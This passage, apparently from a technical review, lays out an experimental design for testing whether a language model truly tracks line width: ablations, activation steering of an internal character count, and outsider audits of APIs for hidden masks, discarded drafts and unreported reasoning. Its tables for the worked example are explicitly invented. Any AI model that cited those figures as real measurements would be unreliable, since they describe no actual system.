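Each control described so far rules out one way of meeting a formal constraint and leaves others open, so a full test has to combine them. No published study seems to have run the whole combination. The design below combines parts that researchers have published separately. The worked example is a company that says its model writes prose in 60-character lines and that 98% of those lines are correct. All results for this model are invented.

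The researcher first has to define a correct line. Here, a line is correct if it has at most 60 characters and the next word would not have fitted. Without the second condition, a model that breaks every line after three words would score 100%. A line can fail by being too long or by breaking too early, and the researcher can learn different things from each failure.

### Step 1: Measure first drafts

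The researcher runs the model's weights directly, under plain sampling with reasoning switched off, and scores the full first output, including any markers. As a baseline, the same model gets the same prompts, but with a request for "short lines" in place of the specific width. Deleting the width instruction entirely would make the baseline too easy to beat, because the model would probably write unbroken paragraphs and score zero.

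The experiments should use the company's temperature setting, since temperature can change compliance a great deal. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison, reporting unmasked compliance beside the masked results, although its models don't write strictly from left to right. Without a mask, Dream-7B's accuracy on a JSON task fell from 63.9% at temperature 0 to 22.3% at temperature 1, largely because far more outputs broke the format. A researcher who tested only at temperature 0 would have overestimated how well the model keeps to the format in ordinary use.

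### Step 2: Add one aid at a time

The researcher then adds each aid to plain sampling separately. For best-of-n, the program draws four versions of each line, plus the first word of the next line, which the checker needs to detect an early break.

| Condition | Correct | Overlong | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short lines", no width given | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 60 characters, plain sampling | 62% | 14% | 24% |
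| With a mask at 60 characters | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| With best of four | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| With one revision after measured feedback | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| With a written count | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| The company's full system | 98% | 0% | 2% |

The instruction adds 56 points, and the mask alone adds another 12. The mask's gain is limited because it only blocks overlong lines, and most of the model's errors are lines that end too early. Best-of-four adds 31 points, a little less than the 36 that the formula for independent drafts allows.

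The four separate gains add up to 87 points, but the full system scores only 36 points above plain sampling. The aids overlap, since revision would also have fixed many of the lines that best-of-four fixes. Each gain therefore measures what an aid can do alone, which may be more than it adds to the full system. Four aids have only 16 combinations, so the researcher can run them all, including the full system with each aid removed in turn.

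### Step 3: Change the width and the text

A model may have learned roughly how long a 60-character line is from seeing a lot of text wrapped at that width. The researcher should therefore ask for widths that are rare in training text, such as 47, 53 or 71, on subjects too recent for the model to have memorised wrapped text about them. If the model follows the request, its average line length should rise by about one character for each character added to the requested width. If it has only learned to write 60-character lines, the average should hardly change.

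The experiments should also vary word length. A model that ended each line after 15 tokens would average 60 characters per line in ordinary prose, at four characters per token, and about 75 on a technical subject, at five. A model that counts characters should stay near 60 on both.

### Step 4: Shift the internal count by ten

The first three steps measure behaviour, and a model could pass them by a route nobody has thought of. Step 4 changes the internal count without changing the text. It builds on an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the end of one prompt. To find out where whole lines break, the researcher has to extend the method to text the model is writing.

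As in that experiment, the researcher subtracts the average activations for the true count and adds those for a count ten higher. The change has to apply at every token once the line is under way, because the model keeps recomputing the count from token lengths and would otherwise recover the true one. It should not apply at newlines, where Haiku stores the widths of earlier lines. Raising those widths along with the current count could cancel the effect. The change should also apply to only one line per text, because a model that infers the limit from earlier lines might keep writing short lines after one unusually short line, without further intervention.

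These details come from Haiku, so a researcher studying another model would first have to find where the count is. The early layers are a sensible place to start, since Moon and colleagues also found that attention outputs in the lower layers are important for controlling length.

Suppose the model's lines average 57 characters, since few words end exactly at the limit. If the model uses the count, raising it by ten should make the line break when it has about 47 characters, and lowering it by ten should let the line run to about 67. A single line can't move by exactly ten, because it has to end between words, but the average over many lines can. The strength of the effect is

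s = −(change in average line length) / (change in internal count)

If the count fully controls the break, s is 1. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) applies the same measure to the model's uncertainty about its next token. The researchers could read this uncertainty from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, but when they steered it across its whole range, the slopes were only 0.011 on chats and 0.035 on web text. Steering a related quantity, surprise, changed the output by roughly the expected amount. A slope near zero for line width would likewise mean the representation the researcher found has almost no influence on the breaks.

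As with ablation, the control is a random change of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also used this control in studying how models settle on a language to write in. The shifted lines should also remain fluent.

### What a mask hides

The company may only allow tests with its mask switched on. The mask then hides one of the two effects:

| | No mask | Mask at 60 characters |
|---|---|---|
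| Count raised by ten | Lines average 47 | Lines average 47 |
| Count lowered by ten | Lines average 67 | No line exceeds 60 |

When the researcher raises the count, the model writes a newline at about 47 characters, and the mask permits this because the line is within the limit. When the researcher lowers the count, the model gives high probability to words that would cross the limit, but the mask removes them, so no change to the model's activations can produce a 67-character line while the mask is working.

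On a masked system, a researcher who only lowered the count would see normal lines and might wrongly conclude that the model has no internal count or doesn't use it. Raising the count is therefore the more useful test. Lowering it still changes the model's probabilities before masking. Near the margin, the feasible mass (the total probability of the allowed tokens) should fall sharply. More lines may also end in stranded short words.

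This asymmetry depends on the rule. If the mask requires exactly 60 characters, it also blocks early newlines, so neither shift can change the line's length and only the probabilities are informative.

### Comparing the internal count with a written one

If the model writes running totals, the researcher can also falsify those, as in the earlier corruption test, and compare the two effects. If the model relies on the written count, raising it by ten should end the line about ten characters early. The mask creates the same asymmetry here, since it prevents a written count that is too low from producing an overlong line.

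The two interventions can interfere with each other. A model may generate each written total partly from its internal count, so raising the internal count could make it write 33 instead of 23. The line would then end early because of the written number. To separate the two effects, a program should put the correct totals into the text while the researcher shifts the internal count. If the line still ends early, the internal count affects the break directly.

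These are the results that would identify each route. The last three columns assume that the aid in question is running:

| Route | First drafts under plain sampling | Internal count raised by 10 | Internal count lowered by 10 | Written count raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tracking | Mostly correct at all widths | Breaks about 10 early | Runs about 10 over | No written count |
| Internal tracking plus a mask | Mostly correct at all widths | Breaks about 10 early | No overlong lines | No written count |
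| Mask, without tracking | Often overlong | No consistent shift | No overlong lines | No written count |
| Discarded or repaired drafts, without tracking | Often wrong | No consistent shift | No consistent shift | No written count |
| Written count | Often wrong when the model can't write numbers | Little change if the written totals are correct | Little change if the written totals are correct | Breaks about 10 early |
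| Habit of writing 60-character lines | Correct near 60, wrong at other widths | No consistent shift | No consistent shift | No written count |

The most ambiguous result would be a model that passes the first three steps but doesn't respond to the shift. It may not use a character count at all, or the researcher may have changed the wrong part of the activations. The studies of Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B showed that the second possibility is realistic. The researcher could conclude only that the model can write these lines without aids, by an unknown mechanism.

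An intermediate slope, such as 0.4, is also hard to interpret. The model may combine the count with another cue, or the intervention may have changed only part of a count that is spread across many dimensions. If the model also writes totals, falsifying them helps to distinguish these cases. If a false total moves the break by six characters, the written count would account for the missing part of the shift. No movement would suggest that the intervention was incomplete or that the model uses a third cue.

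If line lengths shift by ten characters in both directions under plain sampling, this shows that the model uses an internal count to end its lines, but not that it chose earlier words to fit the length.

### What can an outsider learn through an API?

Most people can't run all of this design on a commercial model because they use an API (an interface through which programs send prompts and receive text), and the provider controls everything that happens between the prompt and the returned text. An outsider can still do Step 3 and the baseline from Step 1, but only on the whole service rather than the model alone.

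In 2023, two groups showed that outsiders could infer some decoding settings. Many services draw only from the k most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p). In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues repeated prompts that called for a one-word answer and counted the different answers. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a 20-sided die, only 14 of the 20 numbers came up. With top-k, the number of different answers stays the same from prompt to prompt, while with top-p it depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability. From four prompts, they estimated that ChatGPT used a p of about 0.81, but they could not verify this.

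*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that can also identify temperature and beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once. The method cost between $0.80 and $40 for each of four versions of GPT-3, but it needed the model's own probabilities for its two most likely tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal at most the probability of the drawn token.

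Neither method was designed to find a filter for line width, which allows different tokens as the line fills up. An outsider could adapt the idea by asking the service to break the rule. If it never writes a line of more than 60 characters, even when the prompt demands 80, a fixed filter or a checker is the likely reason. If it does write 80, that request had no fixed limit of 60, although a program could have read the new width from the prompt. Ippolito and colleagues note that a service may also return stored answers, send requests to different models or use different settings for different prompts, which would complicate this test too.

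### Comparing the service with a local copy

Outsiders can do much more when the weights are public. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) check whether an API serves the model it claims to. For each of 100 prompts, they take one response from the API and 100 from a trusted local copy. They rank each token in a response by its place in the local model's list of likely tokens, then average the logarithms of those ranks to score the response. They then find where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the two systems are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its positions over many prompts should be evenly spread.

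The test reliably detected hidden system prompts and replacement by a different model. It also detected fine-tuning and changes in temperature or top-p. It was less reliable for models compressed to 4 bits per weight and mostly failed at 8 bits. A positive result shows only that something differs, and Zhu and colleagues did not try the test on masks or discarded drafts.

For line width, comparing compliance rates is simpler. If the local copy gets 62% of lines right under plain sampling and the API gets 98%, the service is doing something extra. The rank-based test might then help to identify it. Discarding drafts, unlike masking, preserves the model's distribution among valid texts, so an auditor could discard the local copy's failed lines and compare the rest with the API's lines. A match would suggest discarded drafts, or another method that produces a similar distribution. A mismatch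 would suggest a mask, a revision or some other change. Nobody seems to have tried this version of the test.

Small formatting differences could mislead the auditor. Zhu and colleagues found that one API always dropped the space at the start of a response, which caused a large difference between the models on another test. With a 60-character limit, one missing space can make a 61-character line count as correct.

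A stricter check uses the random numbers behind each draw. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed. At each step, both add the same random noise g to the model's scores ℓ for the possible tokens and select the token with the highest value of

ℓ + T · g

where T is the temperature. Tiny numerical differences between computers prevent a perfect match, but more than 98% of tokens agreed. Tokens forced by a mask would tend to disagree near the margin. A discarded draft should also be detectable, because the published text would follow from a different seed. This works only if the verifier chooses the seed, since a provider that chose it could try several and report the one whose draft passed.

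Karvonen and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough for a provider to send compressed copies of the model's activations. The provider could write the text by any method, run the model over the finished text and send those activations, which would match the text perfectly without showing how it was produced.

### What probabilities, response times and token counts show

When the weights are secret, the evidence is indirect. One test is possible if the API reports the probability of each token it draws and lets the user supply the start of a line. With a limit of 20 characters, the user can supply "The cat sat on the", draw the next token many times, and add up the probabilities of the distinct tokens that fit. Ellis and colleagues use similar repeated sampling to collect probabilities, but for another purpose. If " mat" ever appears, no working mask was applied to that request. If only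 a newline and " a" appear and their probabilities add up to 1, either a mask has rescaled them or the model itself gives " mat" zero probability.

The interpretation depends on whether the service computes the probabilities before or after masking. In the earlier example of a model that ignores the limit, " a" had a probability of 4% before masking and 40% after. If the service reported 4%, a reader could see that the choice was forced, but 40% would look normal. Discarded drafts can't be detected from the probabilities in either case, because each token in the surviving draft has the same probability it would have had if that draft were the only one.

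Response times are just as hard to interpret. When a service streams tokens, a user can time the wait for the first token and the gaps between later ones (*Mirage*, 2026). The first wait mostly reflects queueing and prompt processing, but hidden reasoning or drafting would lengthen it too. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark for finding financial data, reasoning raised the median response time of OpenAI's model from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds, a factor of 3.2. For Claude and Google's models, the factor was only about 1.2, a difference that changes in server load could easily mask.

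A pause near the end of each line could come from a program checking lines before releasing them, or from speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Many providers probably use speculative decoding. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that the time per token then depends on how often the large model accepts the proposed tokens, so line endings may be slow because the small model predicts them badly.

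Ellis and colleagues used the wait for the first token, together with single-token probabilities, to estimate the depth and parameter count of 32 open models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53% on average. Their method doesn't detect filters, drafts or written reasoning.

The most direct evidence of reasoning is the provider's own count of reasoning tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists fields in which OpenAI and Anthropic report this count for a request. If accurate, a count of zero is useful evidence against a hidden written tally. A positive count doesn't show what the model wrote, because the same number of tokens could contain a character count, a plan for the poem or several complete drafts. The summary of the reasoning may not show it either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 human rights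 cases with three prompts. Answers used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens, depending on the prompt, and the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three prompts.

Researchers have proposed ways to check these reports. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) tries to estimate the amount of reasoning from outside, and *CoIn* (2025) has a trusted third party check fingerprints of the hidden tokens. CoIn detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%, but it is meant to catch providers that bill for more tokens than the model generated. Someone testing a formal constraint needs to know whether the service did more work than it reported. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) extends the billing problem to hidden model calls, but a user can't tell from the bill if a provider generates eight drafts and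 charges for one. Without a shared seed or access to the provider's logs, the user has to trust the provider's claim that there was only one draft and no unreported reasoning.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments could give outsiders a little evidence about the mechanism. The string "@@" disrupted Haiku's line breaks, and it also caused errors when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. An outsider could ask a service to continue wrapped text containing either "@@" or an ordinary pair of letters. A program that measures lines would treat both pairs alike, so a clear difference in where the lines break would suggest that the model's own computation helps to place the breaks. Finding no difference would show little, because another model may count in a way that "@@" doesn't disrupt.

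If none of these extra tests gives a clear answer, an outsider can still report how often the service wrote correct 60-character lines during the test, that it did so much more often than without the instruction, and that it adjusted to unusual widths. These findings describe the model together with any programs around it. They would be equally true of a model that tracks the width internally and of one that ignores it but has a good checker discarding its failures.
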